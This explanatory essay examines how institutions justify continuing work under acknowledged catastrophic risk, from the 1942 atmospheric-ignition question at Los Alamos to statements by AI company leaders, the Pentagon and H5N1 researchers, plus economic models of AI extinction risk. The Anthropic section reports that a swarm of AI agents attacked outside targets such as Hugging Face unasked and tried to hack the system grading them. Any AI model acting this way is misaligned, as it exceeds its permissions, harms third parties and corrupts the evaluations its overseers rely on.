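# How institutions justify going on under acknowledged catastrophic risk

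## What does it mean to go on under an acknowledged catastrophic risk?

Some institutions continue work that they acknowledge could end in catastrophe. They include several AI companies, states that keep nuclear weapons, and some laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. They defend continuing in three main ways: the benefits are worth the risk, they will stop or add protections if danger appears, and someone else would do the work anyway. Traces of all three arguments appeared during the Second World War, when American physicists asked whether the bomb they were designing might set fire to the atmosphere.

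### The worry about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met with a few physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One idea was to use the heat of a fission bomb to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, one of the group, pointed out that the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe himself worked on the problem and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

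Teller then put Emil Konopinski on the calculation. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the result in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test, though Bethe insisted that the answer was clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the reasoning in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A patch of burning air can spread only if fusion heats it faster than it loses heat. The three physicists assumed close to the worst case for heating. They assumed that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei passed on 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most it plausibly could, and they estimated how often nuclei fuse from their size, as if every hard enough collision led to a reaction. To estimate the heat loss, they traced the energy from the fast nuclei to the surrounding electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent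 to X-rays, so that energy escapes.

Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the three called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. No bomb could heat the air anywhere near that point. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around an exploding bomb at about a million degrees, a hundred-thousandth of that temperature.

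The three physicists still wrote that further work was "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experiment behind it. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure this, and Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why the measurements were needed. Fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) described a later check at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. His staff modelled a 375-megaton explosion and assumed that nitrogen was five times as reactive as the size of its nuclei would suggest. In the model, the burning died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

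The best-known number in the story is much less well supported. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in one million, and calculation put it slightly lower. (Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.) When a radiation physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe rejected the whole account, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he later added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's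 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe is probably right about the number. LA-602 compares energies, and a ratio of energies is not a probability, so it is hard to see what calculation could have produced "slightly less" than three in a million. But the physicists had not always sounded so sure. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in his 1946 article he called a fresh check before the test of any improved bomb "absolutely essential". Teller, in a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, said the later work raised their assurance from "one in a million" to "none at all". These remarks make most sense as doubts about the physicists' own reasoning. Whether air can burn in this way is a fixed fact, so the later work reduced only the chance that they had made a mistake.

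Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this chance deserved more attention than it got. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the internal reviewers wanted the bomb to work. He points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test that yielded about three times the expected 5 megatons because the designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the earlier one about the atmosphere, and they knew more by then.

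### Acknowledged, denied, unknown and concealed risks

Before Teller raised the danger, it was an unknown risk. An institution can deserve blame for not looking, but it cannot give reasons for accepting a danger that nobody has thought of. The lithium-7 in Castle Bravo was also an unknown risk.

Once Oppenheimer had boarded the train to see Compton, the project's leaders were treating ignition as a real possibility while the work continued. They acknowledged the risk among themselves but concealed it from everyone else, including the people who would have died with them. An institution can therefore acknowledge a risk internally while hiding it from outsiders, and Ord objects mostly to the concealment. He doubts that one nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking was thorough enough.

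By the morning of Trinity, Bethe denied the risk. He told Horgan that he was completely certain and worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Bethe remembered Enrico Fermi's offer to take bets on the end of the world as a joke to relieve the tension, though people often retell it as a sign of real doubt. If such a denial is well founded, there is nothing to justify, and if it is wrong, the mistake is about physics and better physics can correct it. Physicists who run particle colliders have since denied catastrophic risk from their own machines in much the same way.

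An institution that acknowledges a catastrophic risk has publicly granted that the chance of catastrophe is real and that its own work contributes to it, which critics usually have to fight to establish. It can no longer plead ignorance, so the remaining question is whether its reasons for going on are good. The Trinity test was not a case of this sort for Bethe, at least, although in the popular version of the story the scientists thought they might destroy the world and went ahead with the test anyway.

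### Measuring the risk

Imagine a laboratory deciding whether to start a project with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people. Its rivals are already running similar projects, which together carry a 10% chance of the same catastrophe, and the two risks are independent.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction | A 2% chance of a billion deaths |
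| Absolute risk | The whole chance of catastrophe that an activity carries, whatever others do | 2% for the laboratory's project |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise | The laboratory stays out and the world faces 10% |
| Marginal risk | The chance of catastrophe that one actor adds to the risk others already create | 11.8% with the laboratory, 10% without it: 1.8 percentage points |
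| Expected loss | The chance of a harm multiplied by its size | 2% of a billion: 20 million deaths |

The 11.8% is the chance that at least one of the two goes wrong, or 1 − (0.90 × 0.98).

Marginal risk depends on what would happen without the laboratory, and people disagree about that. Suppose that, if the laboratory stayed out, a newcomer would hire its staff and run the identical project. The total risk would be 11.8% either way, so the laboratory's marginal risk is zero. Or suppose that rivals feel shamed by the laboratory's presence and take more care, which lowers their risk from 10% to 7%. The total risk is then 8.9% with the laboratory and 10% without it, so its marginal risk is negative. The laboratory's absolute risk is 2% in every case.

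Measured by expected loss, Compton's supposed limit of three chances in a million was strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone comes to an expected loss of about 7,000 deaths, while the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 150,000. But this measure excludes everyone who would never have been born, and under it a small chance of losing everybody is equal to the certain loss of a small town. Whether that is the right way to count is a moral question.

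### The three arguments

Each argument combines factual premises about how the world is, or how it would be if someone acted differently, with moral premises about what an actor may do, given the facts.

Benefit accounting runs like this:

1. The activity will bring benefits of a certain expected size. (Factual)
2. It carries a certain chance of catastrophe. (Factual)
3. On a common scale, the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, catastrophe included. (Mixed: the sums are factual, but the weight given to each life and each benefit is moral)
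4. An actor may do whatever has greater expected benefits than expected harms. (Moral)
5. So the actor may go on.

Compton weighed things this way when, in Buck's account, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He compared the worst result of not having the bomb with the worst result of building it, and judged the second to be worse.

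The argument from conditional safeguards relies on a trigger, meaning an observation that is supposed to set off the promised response:

1. Before the activity becomes catastrophic, it will give an observable sign of danger. (Factual)
2. The actor will notice the sign in time. (Factual)
3. The actor will then add protections, delay or stop, even at a high cost to itself. (Factual)
4. That response will be enough to prevent the catastrophe. (Factual)
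5. An actor may start something dangerous if it will hold back before the danger becomes serious. (Moral)
6. So the actor may go on for now.

The three-in-a-million limit, if Compton ever set it, was a safeguard of this type. The trigger was the result of a calculation, and the promised response was to abandon the bomb.

The replacement argument is about what others would do:

1. If the actor refuses, someone else will do the same thing. (Factual)
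2. The substitute will be at least as dangerous. (Factual)
3. So refusing will not lower the chance of catastrophe, and may raise it. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. An actor may do what leaves the world no worse off than refusing would. (Moral)
5. So the actor may go on.

Ball writes that in 1942 Compton and Oppenheimer, fearing a German bomb, decided that they had to press ahead and work out the risk of ignition along the way. Bethe reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. He thought it "a terrible thing", but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would have had the same idea.

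### Where the arguments conflict

Institutions often use two or three of these arguments together, as though each added support to the others. Sometimes one takes support away.

If the calculation had come out at four in a million and Compton had kept his promise, the American programme would have stopped. But, as Ord notes, a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster. If the Germans were sure to test a bomb anyway, an American halt would have saved nobody. The fourth premise about safeguards, that stopping prevents the catastrophe, therefore contradicts the first premise about replacement, that someone else will go ahead regardless. An actor can try to keep both premises by saying that rivals would replace it today but will be unable to when the trigger appears, or by promising to stop only if they stop too. In the case of the atmosphere, it could also have warned them,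 since nitrogen behaves the same way for everyone. Each of these repairs adds a factual premise that needs its own evidence.

If others would do the same work anyway, a laboratory can claim less of the benefit as well as less of the harm. Suppose that its project would save 30 million lives, against an expected loss of 20 million, and that there is a 90% chance of an identical project taking its place. The laboratory's own contribution is then 3 million lives saved and about 2 million lost (a little less, because its risk overlaps with the one its rivals already create). The ratio is still roughly three to two. An identical substitute reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it cannot justify a project that would otherwise do more harm than good. Only a difference between the two projects can do that, for instance if the substitute would arrive later or take less care.

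A laboratory may be tempted to count lives saved against one counterfactual and lives lost against another. Suppose it claims all 30 million lives its project would save, but counts only 2 million of the deaths the project would cause, because someone else would have caused the rest. The project then appears to save fifteen lives for each one lost, but the comparison is coherent only if both figures use the same counterfactual.

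An actor that seriously promises to stop under certain conditions also has to include the chance of stopping when it estimates the project's benefits. If there is a one-in-three chance that those conditions are met and the project ends before it delivers anything, the expected benefits fall by a third. An actor that counts the benefits in full is assuming that it will never have to keep its promise.

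### What would show an argument false

Evidence can show that a factual premise is wrong. LA-602 assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse no more readily than their size allows. Its margin was only a factor of 1.6 at its narrowest, so that part of the argument would have failed if Oak Ridge had measured twice the assumed rate at those energies. The separate argument that no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature would still have held. The assumption about lithium-7 was also a factual premise, and the explosion itself refuted it. When the possible harm is the end of civilisation, the evidence has to come before the disaster, from sources such as measurements, near misses, or the record of whether institutions kept earlier promises and whether rivals stepped in when someone withdrew.

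A moral premise can be challenged with a counterexample, a case in which it permits something clearly wrong, but no measurement can refute it. One such premise is that an actor may do whatever leaves the world no worse off than refusing would. If a man takes a sleeping drunk's wallet, correctly certain that the next person along would have taken it, this rule permits the theft. Someone who wants to keep the rule can accept that result or narrow the rule, perhaps to cases where acting makes the harm smaller. Anyone relying on the narrower rule must then show that the substitute would do more harm, not just as much.

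## What reasons do AI companies, defence ministries and laboratories give?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, called in a one-sentence statement for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed it, as did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the early work on neural networks. Elon Musk did not sign it, but in March he had signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

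In that sentence, the three chief executives acknowledged the risk but did not explain why their companies should keep building. They have since given their reasons, most fully in the autumn of 2026.

### Anthropic

The longest defence is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei published it on 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He starts with the benefits of AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and help to revive democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

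He then lists the dangers: people could lose control of AI systems, attackers could use them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and AI could seriously disrupt the economy. Refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or just leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but rushing to build it would be "reckless". Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so push its competitors to compete on safety.

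Two developments had convinced Amodei that this was no longer enough. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

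He proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

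Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This is a replacement argument in which a longer lead allows more caution.

In November 2026, Amodei responded to the objection that building AI is a gamble in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that people sometimes picture it as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, what safeguards they add against misuse, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he wrote, "we can make [the risks] very small". In September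 2025 he had told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two remarks are compatible if the 25% already includes his guess about how well developers will choose.

Anthropic's own contribution is supposed to be a race to the top, in which a careful company leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Rivals can copy the methods it publishes, and they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He concludes that the overall risk from AI could be lower with Anthropic than without it. He admits that the strategy has a drawback, because it works best when Anthropic is ahead, and being ahead "also accelerates the field".

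His main justification is that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added in brackets after the last reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

That sentence contains all three arguments for continuing. The promise in brackets is a conditional safeguard, triggered by a change of mind. Amodei does not say there what test result or accident would prompt that change, or who at Anthropic would decide. He also does not say whether the company would stop even if an authoritarian state were close behind.

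Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping is infeasible. If one company declined to build powerful AI, he wrote, others would do it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* quotes him calling the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

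Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that the risks can become small but hardly argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The two largely agree on China. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei writes later in the essay that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

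### OpenAI

Altman endorsed the September essay within hours and published a longer reply two days later. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He wrote that the public deserves confidence that AI companies will act responsibly, and that if the companies cannot provide it, there is "no reason any of us should come to work".

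Like Amodei, Altman distinguished pacing from stopping. But he was blunter about competition, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That rules out one use of the replacement argument, the excuse that a company has to cut corners because its rivals do, but is compatible with the milder claim that a company may keep building because its rivals will.

In October Altman told a Politico podcast that the world should accept some "bad things" from AI because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would refuse to restrict access severely even if that guaranteed no major hacks and no scams. He would accept "bounded risks", ones "that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". Altman therefore weighs benefits against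 ordinary harms but holds that no benefit justifies catastrophic risk. This argument requires some way to tell which kind of risk a new model carries before anyone builds it.

OpenAI's fullest corporate statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, followed on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They cited scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease, and national security, including defence against cyberattacks. They added that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

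The same post comes closer than the other OpenAI statements here to setting a condition for stopping. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their reasoning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

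OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The second principle requires developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they continue, whereas under Amodei's promise he would continue until he stopped believing that safe building is possible. However, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities improve. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

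OpenAI also promised, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The promise did not cover a reckless rival.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Hassabis has published less justification. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that, with the help of AI, the end of disease might be within reach in a decade or so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published the same month by researchers at Google DeepMind who expect AGI to bring transformative benefits, sets out to address harms grave enough "to significantly harm humanity". Berkowitz reports that Hassabis responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that it "points towards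 the right path forward", though the details needed working through. None of these statements includes a condition for stopping.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. The pressure not to slow down alone explains why companies go on. To justify going on, they must also claim that a company that held back would achieve nothing or make things worse.

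Musk admits the risk most starkly. He answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. In the same week, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). That figure is second-hand, but it fits what Musk has said publicly for years. In an interview on 1 December, he still put the chance above zero (Sina, *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零*, 2026).

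Elon Musk's main reason for building AI is that others will. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. Two years later, at the launch of Grok 4, he gave a reason that fits none of the three arguments. He thought AI would probably turn out well, but he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He has not said publicly what would make him stop.

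### The Pentagon

Amodei's critics in September included David Sacks, a former Trump administration official. Berkowitz reports that Sacks and others in Silicon Valley warned that a slowdown would let adversaries without such qualms catch up. The Pentagon had already adopted similar reasoning as official policy.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior commanders and officials a memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He judged, without giving an estimate of either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

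Hegseth also did not define "imperfect alignment", so he admitted less than the AI companies have. He may have been thinking of chatbots that make embarrassing mistakes. But one of the seven projects he ordered in the memo is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A misaligned agent could do a lot of harm in that role.

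Most of the memo is about removing delays. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute, and he told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks". The memo's public text has no condition for slowing down or stopping, although a classified annex covers further projects.

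### The order to test nuclear weapons

President Trump gave a similar reason on 30 October 2025, hours before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of "other countries testing programs". In the same post, he wrote that he had renovated the American arsenal in his first term, and that because of the weapons' "tremendous destructive power" he "HATED to do it but had no choice". Global Security Review's *Understanding President Trump's Truth Social Post on Nuclear Testing?* gives the full text.

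It was unclear what Trump had ordered. The United States had not detonated a nuclear weapon since 1992, and CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* notes that no country except North Korea had tested one since the late 1990s. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests American warheads. Some people therefore took Trump to mean missiles and other delivery systems, which the armed forces test regularly. If he did mean explosions, his factual premise was true only if other countries were carrying them out in secret.

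American officials have since alleged that China does so. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), the Energy Department agency that maintains US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation.

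Trump's reason differs from the standard replacement argument, since an American test does not take the place of a Chinese one. He claims that the United States is entitled to do what others already do. The phrase "on an equal basis" might imply that it would stop if they stopped, but he did not say so. The Kremlin soon used the same reasoning. PBS's *Trump appears to suggest the U.S. will resume testing nuclear weapons* reports its warning that Russia would respond in kind to any nuclear test. Governments also have a much older and more general argument for keeping nuclear weapons at all, that the threat of retaliation prevents war.

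### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person but has killed about half the people known to have caught it. The experiments caused an international dispute, and in January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such work.

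Kawaoka defended the research that month in the journal *Nature*. He argued that H5N1 viruses in the wild already pose a threat because they mutate constantly and might evolve to spread between people. If scientists know which mutations make that possible, he argued, they can watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines in time.

Anthony Fauci's institute at the US National Institutes of Health had helped to pay for both experiments. In the journal *mBio* in October 2012, he described a worst case in which a less careful scientist copies such an experiment, catches the virus and starts a pandemic. He still stood by his earlier judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks, arguing that a pandemic is more likely to begin in nature.

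When 40 researchers, again including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced the end of the pause in January 2013, they too conceded that the work was "not without risks" but concluded that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks". This is benefit accounting, but part of it resembles the replacement argument, except that nature, rather than a rival, is expected to do the same thing anyway. The researchers said that scientists should resume only where their governments and institutions had approved the work, and not yet in the United States, which was still deciding on its rules. They did not name a finding or an accident that would make them stop for good.

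### The reasons side by side

The table covers only the statements described above. The four AI companies have also published formal safety policies with more detailed conditions.

| Institution | Risk admitted | Main argument for continuing | Stated condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and safe building is possible | Anthropic comes to believe that safe building is impossible; no test named |
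| OpenAI | Humanity loses control of its future, or a few people gain extreme power | The benefits make smarter AI "imperative" | No superintelligence if it means surrendering human control; proposed industry thresholds that require proof of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Extinction (2023 statement), significant harm to humanity | AI could bring transformative benefits, such as the end of disease | None stated |
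| xAI (Musk) | AI destroys humanity; a 10% to 20% chance, by Cruz's account | A pause is unrealistic, so it is better to build AI well | None stated |
| US Department of War | "Imperfect alignment", with no indication of how bad it could be | Military AI is a race, and moving too slowly is the greater risk | None in the public memo |
| President Trump, on nuclear testing | The weapons' "tremendous destructive power" | Other countries are testing | None stated; "on an equal basis" may imply one |
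| H5N1 researchers | An accident or misuse starts a pandemic | The knowledge helps the world to prepare for a virus that nature may produce anyway | No danger sign named; work only with government and institutional approval |

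## Can the benefits outweigh a chance of catastrophe?

Amodei and the H5N1 researchers defend their work partly by citing its benefits, but in the statements described above they don't measure the benefits and the possible catastrophe on the same scale. Two academics have tried to do that for AI.

The case for weighing benefits against a chance of catastrophe starts from the fact that no option is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and someone who holds back a cure for fear of a disaster is accepting some of those deaths. A rule against any chance of catastrophe would also forbid nearly everything, including the choice not to build advanced AI, since a world without it still faces pandemics and nuclear war. So some chance of catastrophe must be worth taking for a large enough benefit, and the dispute is over how large that chance can be.

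### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out when economic growth would justify a risk of extinction. He imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. The planner must decide how long to leave it on to maximise total well-being.

Economists value a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% annual risk of death is therefore as bad for each person as losing 6% of their consumption. The extra growth from AI is worth 10%, so a planner weighing the two would switch the AI on. At a 2% annual risk, the loss would be 12% and the planner would never switch it on.

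As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to what they consume. The planner switches the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as the growth is worth. How soon that happens depends on a number called risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a 33% chance of extinction.
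- If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.
- If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before. The planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

Jones's richer model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes infinite (a "singularity"), and lifespans either stay the same or double. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

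| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7% risk because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American's well-being today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. If the alternative were a stagnant economy, infinite wealth would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth brings people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

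Longer lives have no such ceiling, and Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. He discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate takes away another 1%, so each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5%, which makes the future as a whole worth a third more. That is just enough to compensate for a 25% chance of losing everything, even if nobody gets any richer. So for a planner with γ of 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical benefits.

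Jones warns that he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% and did not aim to give an exact answer. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table allows.

A bigger omission is the option to wait, since the planner in the richer model must either use AI now or never use it. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the tolerable risk for γ of 3 and infinite consumption rises from 27% to 91% if AI also doubles lifespans, because every later generation would live longer too. But a planner who cared that much about later generations would have a strong reason to wait for a safer AI.

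Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, relaxes some of these assumptions. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, which in one case cuts the time the planner runs the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when the planner's risk aversion (γ) is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. More risk-averse planners run the AI so briefly that a pause would remove little risk.

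### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the dangers of AI, takes the medical case much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

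Those people have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live for about 1,400 years. Building it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

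Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is nine years, and if it starts at 5%, there should be no delay. If research never lowers the risk, waiting only means more deaths, and it is better to launch at once even at a 95% risk. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes him more cautious. The best delay for a risk that starts at 20% rises from eight months to two and a half years, and a 50% risk that never falls is no longer worth taking.

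He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, when they can test the system itself. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military, computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

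Bostrom's waiting times are probably too short, because he gives everyone, whatever their age, the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right life expectancy, but it implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people will die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. If his formula used the actual death rate, the eight-month delay would become about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population will age in the meantime.

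Bostrom also tries assuming that people value each extra year of life less than the one before, using an estimate from health economics. The adjustment is mild. Leaving discounting aside, someone with those preferences who expected to live another 40 years would still accept a coin toss between dying at once and living another 102. Bostrom himself says that few people would toss a coin between death and twice their remaining lifespan.

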